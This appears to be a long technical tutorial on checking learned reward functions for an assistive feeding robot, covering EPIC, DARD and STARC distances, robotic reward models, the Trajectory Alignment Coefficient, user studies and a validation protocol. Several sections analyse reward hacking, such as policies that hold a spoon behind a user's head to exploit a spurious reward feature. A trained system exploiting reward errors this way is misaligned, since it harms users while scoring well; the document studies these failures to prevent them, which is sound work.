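Suppose 1% of the chosen positions are behind the mouth and the learned policy always keeps the spoon there. The bound then allows a loss of more than 5,000 points per step, although the most the robot can lose is 30. If none of the chosen positions are behind the mouth, no $K$ is large enough, so the bound doesn't apply. Covering every combination of states and actions evenly guarantees that some $K$ is large enough, but with 1,000 states and 10 actions it can reach 10 million.

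A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that regret will be high, either. In a world that moves to a random state whatever the robot does, every policy earns the same return, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

### EPIC distances in the feeding study

Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC distances between the learned reward and the true reward on data from both the recordings used to train the learned reward and the robot's behaviour while it trained on that reward.

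| Learned reward | Distance on training data | Distance on policy data |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, answers with random errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, answers without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Feeding, food missing from the inputs | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Feeding, all inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |

The reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the policy data. Someone who measured only on the training data would have picked the worse reward. But the differences are small, with all four distances corresponding to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97. The distances are averages over three random seeds, and the paper doesn't report how much the seeds varied, so chance could explain the reversal.

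On the training data, the larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the smaller network's. On the policy data, the larger network's reward had no correlation with the true reward, while the smaller network's still had a correlation of 0.28.

The learned reward whose inputs left out the food was far from the true reward even on the training data, and EPIC could have revealed this before anyone trained a policy. EPIC is less useful when the learned reward relies on a pattern that holds throughout the training data but fails elsewhere, as with the spoon's position.

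The error-free reward with all inputs seems to appear twice in the table, with the same distance on training data but distances of 0.130 and 0.309 on policy data. The policy data probably came from different policies, so the policy-data distances are comparable only within each pair of rows.

Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results across a range of coverage distributions, and suggested using random actions to cover all realistic transitions. The feeding recordings also contained random actions, but these rarely moved the spoon behind the head. In simulation, an engineer can place the spoon on every side of the head, at many tilts and speeds. Data from the trained policy is also worth adding, although this requires training a policy, which EPIC otherwise avoids.

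### DARD and STARC

EPIC's random draws can produce physically impossible steps. The feeding network's inputs include the spoon's previous and current positions. If EPIC draws these independently, the spoon can be at the lips and, a tenth of a second later, a metre away. The training data contained nothing like this, so the network's output is arbitrary, but EPIC includes it in the average.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces DARD, a distance between reward functions that uses a model of the robot's movements to sample steps that could happen. It assumes the robot will move in much the same way when someone uses it as it did in training. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible steps in their distance, EPIC, because a step that is impossible in training may be possible elsewhere. DARD therefore seems the better choice when one arm will keep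 feeding one user, and EPIC when the reward has to work on a different arm. Tien and colleagues suggest DARD might detect misidentified rewards better, but they didn't test it.

Both distances also need enough data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where the sample contains only a small part of the possible transitions.

*STARC* (2023) identifies a weakness in EPIC that better coverage doesn't fix. Suppose the user coughs in half of all steps, whatever the robot does. Two rewards both add 10 points when the user is quiet and subtract 10 when they cough. One also adds 1 point for a fast step and subtracts 1 for a slow step, and the other does the reverse. Coughing accounts for most of the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.98 and their EPIC distance is only 0.10, even though the best policy under one reward is the worst under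 the other.

The EPIC bound still holds in this example, but it allows a loss of at least 16 points per step when the most the robot can lose is 2. *STARC* proves that every distance built like EPIC has this weakness. A small distance doesn't guarantee that the regret is small compared with the gap between the best and worst policies.

STARC distances avoid this by averaging each reward over the states that an action could lead to, which turns the coughs into a constant. They then remove shaping, scale both rewards to the same size and measure how far apart they are. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and vice versa. But calculating the distance requires knowing how likely each action is to lead to each state, which is hard to estimate for a robot arm near a moving person.

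### Why low training error doesn't guarantee low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a learned reward that is accurate on its training distribution can still produce a bad policy. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward. Their main results assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

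They prove that a low enough error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every combination of state and action. A simple version of the argument shows how low the error has to be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error and $d$ the share of the data taken up by the rarest combination. The error on any one combination can't exceed $\varepsilon/d$, or it would push the average above $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ steps, the learned reward can therefore overrate the bad policy by at most $T\varepsilon/d$ and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so

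$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2T\varepsilon}{d}$$

Suppose a bite lasts 200 steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data cover 10,000 combinations equally. To guarantee a regret of at most 20 points out of a possible 200, the average error cannot exceed 0.000005. Real data cover the combinations much less evenly, so the limit on the error would be even stricter.

However, Fluri and colleagues show that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward with that error and high regret. This can happen whenever a bad policy mostly does things that are rare in the data. If situations behind the head make up 0.5% of the data, a reward can give those situations the highest possible score and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error is at most 0.5% of the reward range, but the best policy under that reward goes behind the head and stays there.

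Collecting data more evenly doesn't always help, because when a task has enough separate ways to fail, every data distribution covers some of them poorly. For example, if a robot has 200 bad ways to behave that share no combinations of state and action, at least one of them makes up at most 0.5% of the data.

They also show that the mismatch can persist when training penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy, and when the error is measured by how well the reward predicts choices between trajectories. These results show that the mismatch can happen, but not how often a reward fitted to ordinary data will have its errors where they do the most harm.

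### Why more accurate rewards still tend to give better policies

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found that accuracy was a good guide to policy performance. They trained vision-language models, which take in images and text, to judge many robots and tasks. Given an instruction and a video of an attempt, the model grades the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

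On three simulated tasks, the researchers compared an untrained model with versions of it from different stages of training. They measured each one's error on held-out episodes and used its grades to train a policy. More accurate models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

They also tried two reward models on a real robot arm. On their benchmark, RoboReward's grades were off by 0.67 on average, and those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91.

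| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the order is the same on both tasks.

These findings are compatible with Fluri's, because accuracy can be related to performance across many rewards without guaranteeing how well any particular one performs. In Tien and colleagues' feeding results, for example, the success rate rose with held-out accuracy but stayed far below the rate achieved with the true reward.

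The set-up in *RoboReward* was also more forgiving. The robots began with policies learned from demonstrations, so they were probably less likely to reach unfamiliar situations than a robot learning from scratch. The reward was a single grade at the end of each attempt, so a robot that fooled the model could get one undeserved 5 but couldn't collect points at every step by holding a spoon behind someone's head.

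The test data also covered many kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues created extra failures by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with instructions the robot hadn't followed. Without these examples, a smaller version of their model did just as well on a part of the benchmark that came from a single type of robot (an error of 0.80 against 0.81). On the whole benchmark, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, so a test limited to that type of robot would have missed the problem.

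In their November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues explain more generally that the harder a program searches for high scores, the more accurate the reward has to be. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting an error, and the learned reward scores exploits above all other attempts. A program that picks the best of 5 attempts has a 0.5% chance of picking an exploit. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000, the number of bites in Tien and colleagues' training runs, it is 99%. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by repeating whatever scored well.

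A reward can therefore be good enough to choose between two recorded bites and still not be good enough to train on.

### Current general-purpose reward models

Engineers increasingly start from a reward model that others have trained on data from many robots. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. It learned to estimate progress during successful demonstrations and to pick the better of two trajectories. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts, for which nobody had recorded the robot's progress.

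Robometer's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task with a Kendall's tau of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the better of two RoboReward models. A version of Robometer trained on progress alone reached only 0.31. In a test on a real robot, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score to attempts that picked up the wrong object.

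*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.40 on RoboReward's benchmark, compared with 0.67 for RoboReward and 0.55 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. On Robometer's ranking test, however, GPT-6 Astra did better than FLORA, with a tau of 0.82 against 0.72.

FLORA also labels individual half-second steps as normal, suboptimal or failed. On 40 recordings of two-armed robots, it found 53% of the failed steps, while none of the general-purpose models found more than 12%, but it labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. At that rate, a feeding arm would raise a false alarm roughly every five seconds, which might be tolerable when sorting recordings but not during a meal.

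The November survey tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. They were much worse at detecting when a robot undid its own progress. RoboReward's final scores were among the best for filtering attempts, but its score dropped in only 4% of the moments when the robot lost progress. None of the evaluators could report that the camera view was missing something needed to judge the attempt. This matters for feeding, because the robot's hand can easily block the view of the mouth.

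Value-order correlation, a popular measure, checks whether a model's scores rise over time in videos of successful attempts. FLORA scores above 0.98 on it, but the survey found that a program that only reads the clock scores a perfect 1. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully, and that an accurate measure of progress can be unsuitable for controlling a robot. Engineers should therefore test a reward model on the job they want it to do.

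### Task success is not a user's preference

These benchmarks mostly measure whether the robot followed the instruction. RoboReward gives its top grade, 5, when the final state meets every requirement of the task. Two bites that deliver the food would both get a 5, even if one came in too fast for the user. A model could make no errors on the benchmark and still be unable to predict which bite the user would choose.

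Robometer's comparisons don't capture personal preferences either, although the paper calls them preferences. A program created the labels, and nobody said which of two successful attempts they liked more. The program marked successful attempts as better than failures, attempts at the right task as better than attempts at another, and videos played forwards as better than videos that rewind.

FLORA comes closer because it can grade a robot against a rubric, a list of steps with points for each. A user could give 0.6 points for delivering the food and 0.4 for stopping 5 centimetres from the lips. Measured against human graders' scores on 40 robot recordings, FLORA's rubric scores had an error of 0.065 and GPT-6 Astra's had an error of 0.036. Models can therefore apply a written rubric quite accurately. But the user has to know what they want and put a number on it, which is the difficulty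 that comparisons are meant to avoid.

Testing a reward for one user in simulation requires a true reward that includes that user's tastes. With simulated people like those of Hinckeldey and colleagues, researchers could learn a reward for each person and report each person's regret separately. Average regret would hide cases where a reward suits most people but leads to movement that is too fast for those who mind speed most.

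## Checking a learned reward with the user

With a real user there is no true reward to compare the learned reward against, so an engineer has to ask the user for more choices between recordings or show them what the robot does after training. Choices are quicker and safer to collect, but showing the robot's behaviour lets the user judge what they will experience.

### Held-out choices from one person

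The usual starting point is held-out accuracy. Suppose a user answers 40 questions and the engineer holds back 8 of them. If the learned reward predicts all 8, its measured accuracy is 100%, but a much worse reward could have been lucky. A reward with a true accuracy of $p$ gets 8 independent answers right with probability $p^8$. This falls to 5% when

$$p=0.05^{1/8}\approx0.69$$

so the one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy is only about 69%. With 7 correct answers out of 8, the bound drops to 53%, which is barely better than guessing. Raising it to 90% would take 29 correct predictions in a row. That is a lot of extra questions for a user with limited movement. Shankar and colleagues argue that comparisons already ask too much of such users, even when a program picks only the most informative pairs.

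These bounds also assume that the test questions are a fair sample of the situations that matter. If only one pair in twenty would expose a mistake, a test of eight random pairs will miss it about two times out of three.

Studies with many participants can pool their answers, which an engineer with one user can't do. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) had 13 people compare 40 pairs of vibrations from a game controller. Their program fitted a Gaussian process to each person's answers, then generated four test comparisons from the vibration it rated best and six others. Four correct predictions for one person give a lower bound of 47% on accuracy, which doesn't rule out guessing. The 52 answers pooled across all 13 people can show that the method works on average.

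Zhang and colleagues also let participants adjust the vibration by hand, and found that the learned favourites were close to the settings people chose. A feeding arm could offer the same check for speed and stopping distance. The check only works for qualities that have a control, and someone has to make sure the user can operate it.

Test questions should include behaviour that the user would reject. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes why this is difficult on a real robot: showing arbitrary movements is unsafe, but a safety filter leaves only acceptable ones. It cites evidence that reward models calibrated on such filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. Its study therefore showed the movements in simulation. For example, a video of a simulated feeding arm hitting someone's cheek with a spoon can test the reward without hurting anyone.

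The questions should also be about the user's own taste, not about instructed preferences like those in *CRED*.

### What likelihood adds to accuracy

Accuracy counts a wrong prediction the same whether the model was confident or unsure. The likelihood of the held-out answers distinguishes the two cases because it depends on the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice.

Suppose two learned rewards each predict 7 of 8 answers correctly, and both give those seven answers a 90% chance. For the remaining answer, one reward gave the user's choice a 40% chance and the other gave it 1%. Their average losses are

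$$\frac{7\times0.105+0.916}{8}=0.21\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{7\times0.105+4.605}{8}=0.67$$

Guessing would score 0.69. One confident mistake has offset almost all the benefit of seven good predictions. The engineer should look at the mispredicted pair first, since the user may have pressed the wrong button or the reward may be badly wrong about something.

In their slider studies, Wilde and colleagues used the log-likelihood of the answers to ten random test questions. They recommend it mainly for comparing methods, because a single value has no direct meaning. It doesn't measure how much the user would like the robot's behaviour. It also depends on how much noise the model assumes in people's answers. A model that assumes a lot of noise gives every slider position a reasonable probability, so a wrong prediction lowers the log-likelihood only a little. A comparison of two rewards should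 therefore use the same test questions and the same assumptions about noise.

### Asking the same question twice

A low score can mean that the reward is wrong or that the user's answers vary. Repeating some questions helps to tell which.

Say a user gives their usual answer to any pair 90% of the time. If they don't remember what they said before, they will agree with themselves on

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

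of repeated questions. Even a perfect reward could predict only 90% of their answers, so a held-out accuracy of 88% would be very good. Another user might agree with themselves 98% of the time, which corresponds to giving their usual answer 99% of the time. For that user, 88% would mean that the reward is missing something.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If half the pairs are obvious and the user guesses on the rest, they agree with themselves 75% of the time. The formula would then give a ceiling of 85%, although no reward could predict more than 75% of their answers. Self-agreement therefore gives an upper limit on how accurately a reward can predict the user's answers, and this limit is rough when the user repeats only a few questions.

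It helps to leave a long gap before each repeat and to swap which clip is on the left. Someone who always presses the left button would agree with themselves every time if the clips stayed in place, but never if they were swapped.

People can also judge consistently by the wrong criteria. *FARPLS* (2024) reports that in a study of 12 people, some overlooked features that didn't stand out and formed biased criteria from what they noticed. The paper introduces an interface that helps people spot the differences between two robot trajectories. In a test where 42 people each compared 105 pairs, it improved consistency without significantly raising mental load. But an interface that draws attention to the spoon's tilt may lead users to care more about tilt than they would at a meal.

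Questionnaires given in advance carry a similar risk. Wilde and colleagues asked people to state their preferences on five aspects of the task before they compared videos, to encourage consistent answers. The resulting answers are easier to predict, but they may reflect the questionnaire as well as the videos.

### How the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient works

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) turns the agreement between a person and a reward function into one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, based it on Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. For each pair that the person compared, the program checks which trajectory has the higher return under the reward function. Then

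$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two agree, $Q$ is the number on which they disagree, $X_0$ is the number tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person called equal.

Suppose a user compares ten pairs of bites. The learned reward agrees with seven answers, disagrees with two, and gives equal returns to one pair for which the user had a preference. The score is

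$$\frac{7-2}{\sqrt{(7+2+1)(7+2+0)}}=\frac{5}{\sqrt{90}}\approx0.53$$

Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 80% accuracy gives 0.6 and guessing gives about 0. It therefore misses the same errors as accuracy. It also tests the reward only if it is computed on answers that weren't used in training. This matters especially if the engineer trained the reward with Soft-TAC, which maximises a smooth version of TAC.

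A neural network almost never gives two bites exactly the same return, so every "about equal" answer from the user lowers its score. If the user has a preference in eight pairs of bites and calls two other pairs equal, a network that agrees with all eight preferences scores only 0.89. An engineer can avoid this by treating very close returns as ties, but has to choose the threshold before looking at the results.

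Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't affect TAC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't affect it either, as long as the two trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. With a shaping bonus based on distance to the mouth, a bite that starts 30 centimetres away gains 30 points and one that starts 10 centimetres away gains 10. If the user prefers the closer start and the unshaped reward scores it 15 points higher, the bonus makes it score 5 points lower. This reduces the reward's TAC, even though the best policy is the same.

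Every pair counts equally toward the score, however serious the disagreement. In the paper's example, a car can drive safely, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble that ends in safe driving 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time. The reward gives 10 points for safe driving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing, so the gamble averages 4 points and ranks above parking. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward agrees with them on the other five pairs, so its TAC is 0.67, the same as that of a reward whose only mistake is harmless. An engineer should therefore read the list of disagreements along with the score.

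The example also shows why it can help to ask the user about risks as well as single recordings. Comparing a safe drive with a parked car would not have revealed that the reward penalizes crashing too little.

### Two studies with people who design rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions in a game called Hungry-Thirsty. A simulated agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners read a ranking of 12 recordings, watched them, and then chose which of two reward functions better matched the ranking. Each worked under three conditions.

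| What participants saw | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward functions alone | 65% | 3.2 |
| The reward functions and TAC | 93% | 2.0 |
| The reward functions, TAC and a chart of both rankings | 95% | 1.8 |

Both improvements in choice were statistically significant. With the reward functions alone, six of the eleven participants did no better than guessing. People were also faster with TAC, taking about six minutes instead of eleven, but this difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The time comparison also left out the time an expert would need to rank the recordings.

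However, the researchers generated the ranking from the number of steps the agent spent without hunger, not from an expert's judgment. They used the same measure to decide which reward had trained better agents, so a high TAC was likely to indicate the better reward. Real people don't always follow a task's score, as *Residual Reward Models* illustrates.

The later moon lander study, in which 11 practitioners tuned reward weights, used the judgements of one of its authors, who compared 148 pairs of landings. Participants saw 15 of those pairs. Each participant worked in only one condition, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one condition to the other. Muslimani and colleagues showed both groups the returns that the participants' own weights gave to each pair, so the TAC score only summarised information that everyone had.

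That summary still seems to have helped. The landing rate was 63% with TAC and 20% without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042), and people with TAC reported a 30% lower workload. But with only six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Both studies tested people who design rewards rather than people who use assistive robots. The participants had technical training that most users of a feeding arm don't have, and they had to work out what somebody else wanted. The results support giving TAC to an engineer who is adjusting a reward to match a user's answers, but they don't show that the user would be happier with the robot.

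### How many answers a TAC score needs

TAC would save a lot of computing if it could predict, before any training, which reward will produce the behaviour people prefer. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tried to use it this way in a racing game. A language model wrote ten reward functions at a time, and the program trained drivers only on the five with the highest TAC. A vision-language model then compared the trained drivers' races in pairs, and its choices were used to calculate TAC in the next round.

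The researchers later checked whether the filter could have worked. They calculated TAC from random subsets of their 400 preferences and predicted that, of any two reward functions, the one with the higher TAC would produce the preferred driver. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 or more preferences. The main experiment had collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter probably hadn't contributed much.

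Even 100 answers may be too few, because the 400 preferences used to test the predictions included the ones used to calculate TAC, which gives larger subsets an advantage. The answers were also noisy, since the vision-language model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs and the judges agreed with each other on 79%. A single careful user might need fewer answers, but nobody has tested that for a feeding arm.

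Part of the problem is that TAC is imprecise when it is calculated from few comparisons. With ten comparisons, changing one answer moves TAC by 0.2. If a reward agrees with a user 80% of the time, its true TAC is 0.6, and the standard error is 0.25 with ten comparisons, 0.13 with forty and 0.08 with a hundred. Forty comparisons are enough to detect a reward that contradicts the user, but too few to choose between two fairly good ones.

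### Comparing the robot's behaviour blind

High agreement on recorded bites is weak evidence about unrecorded ones, so the engineer also has to train a policy and show the user what it does. A quick check is to ask "Do you like this?", much as Wilde and colleagues asked people how well the best trajectory under each learned reward fitted their preferences. But a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the user would have given the robot's default behaviour the same score.

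A blind comparison tests whether the user prefers the robot's learned behaviour to an alternative. The user tries both in random order, without knowing which is which, and picks one. Ideally, the person running the session doesn't know either.

*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used this kind of check for a device that helps people walk. In each of 12 comparisons, participants walked for 20 seconds with each of two assistance patterns and said which they preferred. After a rest, they compared the favourite learned from their choices with altered versions of it, in random order. They judged what they felt, which a video can't convey. Likewise, a person being fed can judge the force and timing of a bite only by taking it.

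The choice of alternative determines what a win means:

- Beating the robot's default behaviour shows that learning the reward was worth the user's time.
- Beating a policy trained on another user's reward shows that the robot has learned something about this person, and not just general good manners.
- Beating slightly altered versions shows that the learned speed or distance is close to the user's favourite.

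If users prefer the learned behaviour to that of a clumsy policy, this shows very little about the learned reward. A user with no preference would pick the learned behaviour in all five of five comparisons 3% of the time, so five out of five is reasonable evidence of a real preference. Four out of five is not, because the same user would pick it at least four times 19% of the time.

A loss may mean that the reward is wrong or that training failed. Scoring both behaviours with the learned reward shows which, as it did for the simulated feeding robot.

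### Recognising one's own preferences

Another approach is to ask the user which version of the robot follows their preferences. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) did this for feeding, shoe fitting and jacket dressing. Before each task, thirty able-bodied adults used a short menu to choose the robot's speed (slow, intermediate or fast), how often it should talk, and one setting specific to the task, such as how close it should come when feeding them.

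The robot then performed the task twice. For two of each person's three tasks, one run followed their choices and the other used deliberately different settings. The remaining task was a control, in which both runs used the same settings and neither followed the person's choices. Participants knew that this could happen. After each task, they said which run had followed their preferences, or that they weren't sure.

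| Task | Correct answers out of 30 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 20 | 67% |
| Shoe fitting | 24 | 80% |
| Jacket dressing | 21 | 70% |
| All tasks | 65 (out of 90) | 72% |

Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so people could often recognise their own settings without having seen the task before. Participants made the most mistakes on the control, where neither run used their preferences. Some picked a run even though they were visibly unsure, and later said they had expected one of the two to use their preferences. The researchers needed the control to see how readily people find a match when there isn't one.

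Feeding was the hardest task to judge. Canal and colleagues kept the range of speeds in this task narrow for safety, which made the two runs more alike. They also suggest that having a robot so close to the face may have distracted people. The spoon was empty and the arm followed recorded movements, so a real meal might give users more information to judge by, or it might distract them more.

People also rated the interaction as more pleasant when the robot used their settings, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 in the control condition. The researchers reported a significant difference for shoe fitting, jacket dressing and all tasks together, but not for feeding alone. These ratings are hard to interpret because participants rated how much they agreed that the task was more pleasant "when it was using the preferences", and those in the control condition had nothing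 to compare it with.

The robot in this study didn't learn a reward, and the alternatives were deliberately different from what people had asked for. A slightly wrong learned reward could easily pass this test. A harder test would compare a policy trained on the user's reward with one trained on the reward of someone with similar tastes. Users should also be asked which run they preferred, since people can recognise the slow approach they asked for but find they like the faster one.

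### A short exam for the reward

In the checks described so far, the user has to answer new questions each time. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a small set of questions that one person could reuse to test any robot, like a driving test. For each question, the robot chooses between two trajectories, and it passes if its choices match the person's.

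They call a robot aligned to within $\varepsilon$ if, from every starting state, its policy earns at most $\varepsilon$ less of the person's return than the best policy would. When both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, each exam question places one limit on the robot's weights. If the person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$, the weights $w$ must satisfy

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)\big)>0$$

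where $\Phi$ is the total of each feature along a trajectory.

Many questions are unnecessary. Suppose the feeding arm's reward has weights $w_1$ for slowness and $w_2$ for tilt, and the user has answered four questions.

| The user prefers the bite that is | Limit on the weights |
|---|---|
| One unit slower, with the same tilt | $w_1>0$ |
| One unit less tilted, at the same speed | $w_2<0$ |
| One unit slower and one unit less tilted | $w_1-w_2>0$ |
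| One unit faster and one unit less tilted | $w_1+w_2<0$ |

Any weights that satisfy $w_1>0$ and $w_1+w_2<0$ also satisfy the other two limits, so the exam needs only two questions. With more features, linear programming can find the unnecessary limits. If the remaining limits exclude every reward that could lead to a worse policy for the user, passing the exam proves that the robot is aligned in that environment.

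In a small grid world with a goal, open ground and water, two questions were enough to check the robot's reward. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering over open ground, and the other that it preferred crossing open ground to crossing water. In a driving simulator with a synthetic user, the best exams classified every test reward correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the synthetic user had answered.

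The results were weaker with real people. In a pilot that used the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of rewards chosen so that about half were aligned. A new exam would probably do worse, because 72% was the best result over a range of settings. The researchers counted a reward as aligned if the best trajectory under it seemed reasonable to them. They acknowledge that this procedure is unjustified, because it ignores states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches.

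The proof depends on conditions that a feeding arm is unlikely to meet. The robot must act optimally for its reward, and the reward must be a weighted sum of features that the user also cares about. Brown and colleagues note that a neural network can learn the features, so they can be as complex as needed. But if no feature represents the food's temperature, a robot can pass every question and still burn the user's mouth. The user's answers must also be reliable, since one wrong answer can make a good reward fail the test or exclude the right one.

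The exam can also be too strict. Questions about two bad bites test whether the robot agrees on which is worse, although a well-behaved robot would never produce either. The researchers therefore remove questions where the estimated difference in return is less than $\varepsilon$.

Testing a learned reward on the answers that trained it is a mistake, because it already fits most of them. A test is more useful later, when an engineer retrains the reward or moves it to a new robot arm. A few stored questions can then quickly show whether something has broken, without asking the user anything new.

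### Meals at home

Some preferences become apparent only in daily life. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, took a feeding robot into the homes of two people who need help with eating. After an introductory meal, each person ate three evaluation meals over four days. They ate alone, in front of the television and with company.

In FEAST, users say or type what they want, and a language model changes the settings of the robot's programmed skills within safety limits set by the designers. FEAST does not learn a reward from comparisons, but the problems that came up would also affect a robot with a learned reward.

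One user asked the robot to move out of the way after every bite because their companion sat directly across from it. The other user's companion sat elsewhere, and the robot was rarely in the way. One user wanted more dip on potato wedges and less on chicken, but the robot had a single setting for both. The robot also mistook one user's lean towards the cup for a nod that meant they had finished, and moved away too soon. If an engineer had recorded bites with only one food and no companion, the comparisons could not have revealed that a user wanted the robot out of the way or wanted different amounts of dip on different foods.

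The researchers recorded several measures worth recording in any home trial. Experimenters had to step in 18 times over the six meals, mostly because of a damaged marker on a mug and an unreliable network. Users asked the experimenters 20 questions. On average across the meals with solid food, the robot picked up 89% of bites and delivered 93%. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the two users averaged 22 and 7. Both said the robot gave them more control over their meals than their human caregivers did.

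Both users had helped design the robot and had co-authored the paper, so they knew the robot unusually well and may have judged it generously. An occupational therapist who was new to the system also preferred their personalised version to the default in all ten scenarios, but knew which version was personalised.

Asking the robot what it had understood also helped. One user asked to confirm the end of each drink with a button, and the language model wrongly applied this to every tool. The user discovered the mistake by asking about the current settings, then corrected the request. An engineer could similarly describe a learned reward in plain words, such as "slower is better, down to about 5 centimetres per second". A user may spot a mistake in that sentence sooner than in a series of videos.

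### A validation protocol

The checks work best in an order that catches bad rewards with little effort and keeps the robot away from the user's face until its reward has passed the earlier checks.

1. Decide what counts as failure before collecting any test answers. A spoon that moves towards the user's eye should fail the reward whatever its average score.
2. Set aside recordings for testing, from several head positions, foods and table layouts. Include behaviour that the user should reject, made in simulation.
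3. Repeat some training questions later in the session with the clips swapped, and work out how often the user agrees with themselves.
4. Test the reward on random held-out pairs. Report the number of correct predictions, the lower bound on accuracy and the average loss, and look at every confident mistake.
5. Test it on pairs chosen to separate the user's likely wishes from what the reward may have learned instead.
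6. Train several policies from different random seeds and watch them all in simulation. Have the user compare clips of them with recordings that they already like, and check whether the reward agrees.
7. Run blind comparisons with the default behaviour and with another user's policy. Include some identical pairs. Start with videos, then use the real arm with an empty spoon, then food.
8. Try the robot at real meals, alone and in company, with a stop button that the user can reach. Count objections, interruptions and each kind of failure.
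9. Repeat a short version whenever the reward, the robot or the user's condition changes.

For step 5, the engineer needs pairs for which the two explanations predict different answers.

| What the user may want | What the reward may have learned | Pair to show |
|---|---|---|
| A slow approach | A level spoon | Slow and tilted, or fast and level |
| The spoon at the mouth | The spoon as far back as possible | Stopping at the lips, or carrying on past the cheek |
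| A moderate speed | The slower the better | Fairly slow, or extremely slow |
| Food in the mouth | The spoon near the mouth | The same movement with the food delivered, or spilled |
| Prompt delivery | Time spent near the mouth | Feeding straight away, or hovering first |

A few such pairs can reveal more than a long random test. If a user makes mistakes 10% of the time and contradicts the reward on three separate pairs of the same kind, the chance that all three answers were mistakes is one in a thousand. These pairs can only test confusions that somebody has thought of, but clips from the trained policy may reveal others.

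A modest version might use 30 training questions, 6 repeats, 10 random test pairs, 8 separating pairs and 8 blind comparisons on video. At 45 seconds each, these 62 questions would take a little over 45 minutes, which is better split over several days. If that is too tiring for the user, the random test pairs are probably the best ones to cut first, since ten of them provide so little evidence.

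## Finding and correcting a wrong reward

When a trained policy behaves badly, either the reward is wrong or training failed to find behaviour that earns it. An engineer needs to know which before changing anything, because collecting more preference comparisons won't fix a training failure, and training longer on a wrong reward only makes the policy better at earning it.

### Is it the reward or the training?

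The test compares a recording of the trained policy with a recording of behaviour the user prefers. Both should start in the same state and last the same number of steps, so that shaping and constants can't affect the result. The engineer adds up the learned reward over each recording. If the policy scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the preferred behaviour scores higher, training didn't optimise the reward well enough, and the engineer should fix that before changing the reward. If the scores are about equal, the reward doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad.

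The simulated running robot that Tien and colleagues studied produced all three results, depending on how many answers they used.

| Training pairs | Learned reward for the trained policy | Learned reward for a good policy | True return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 |

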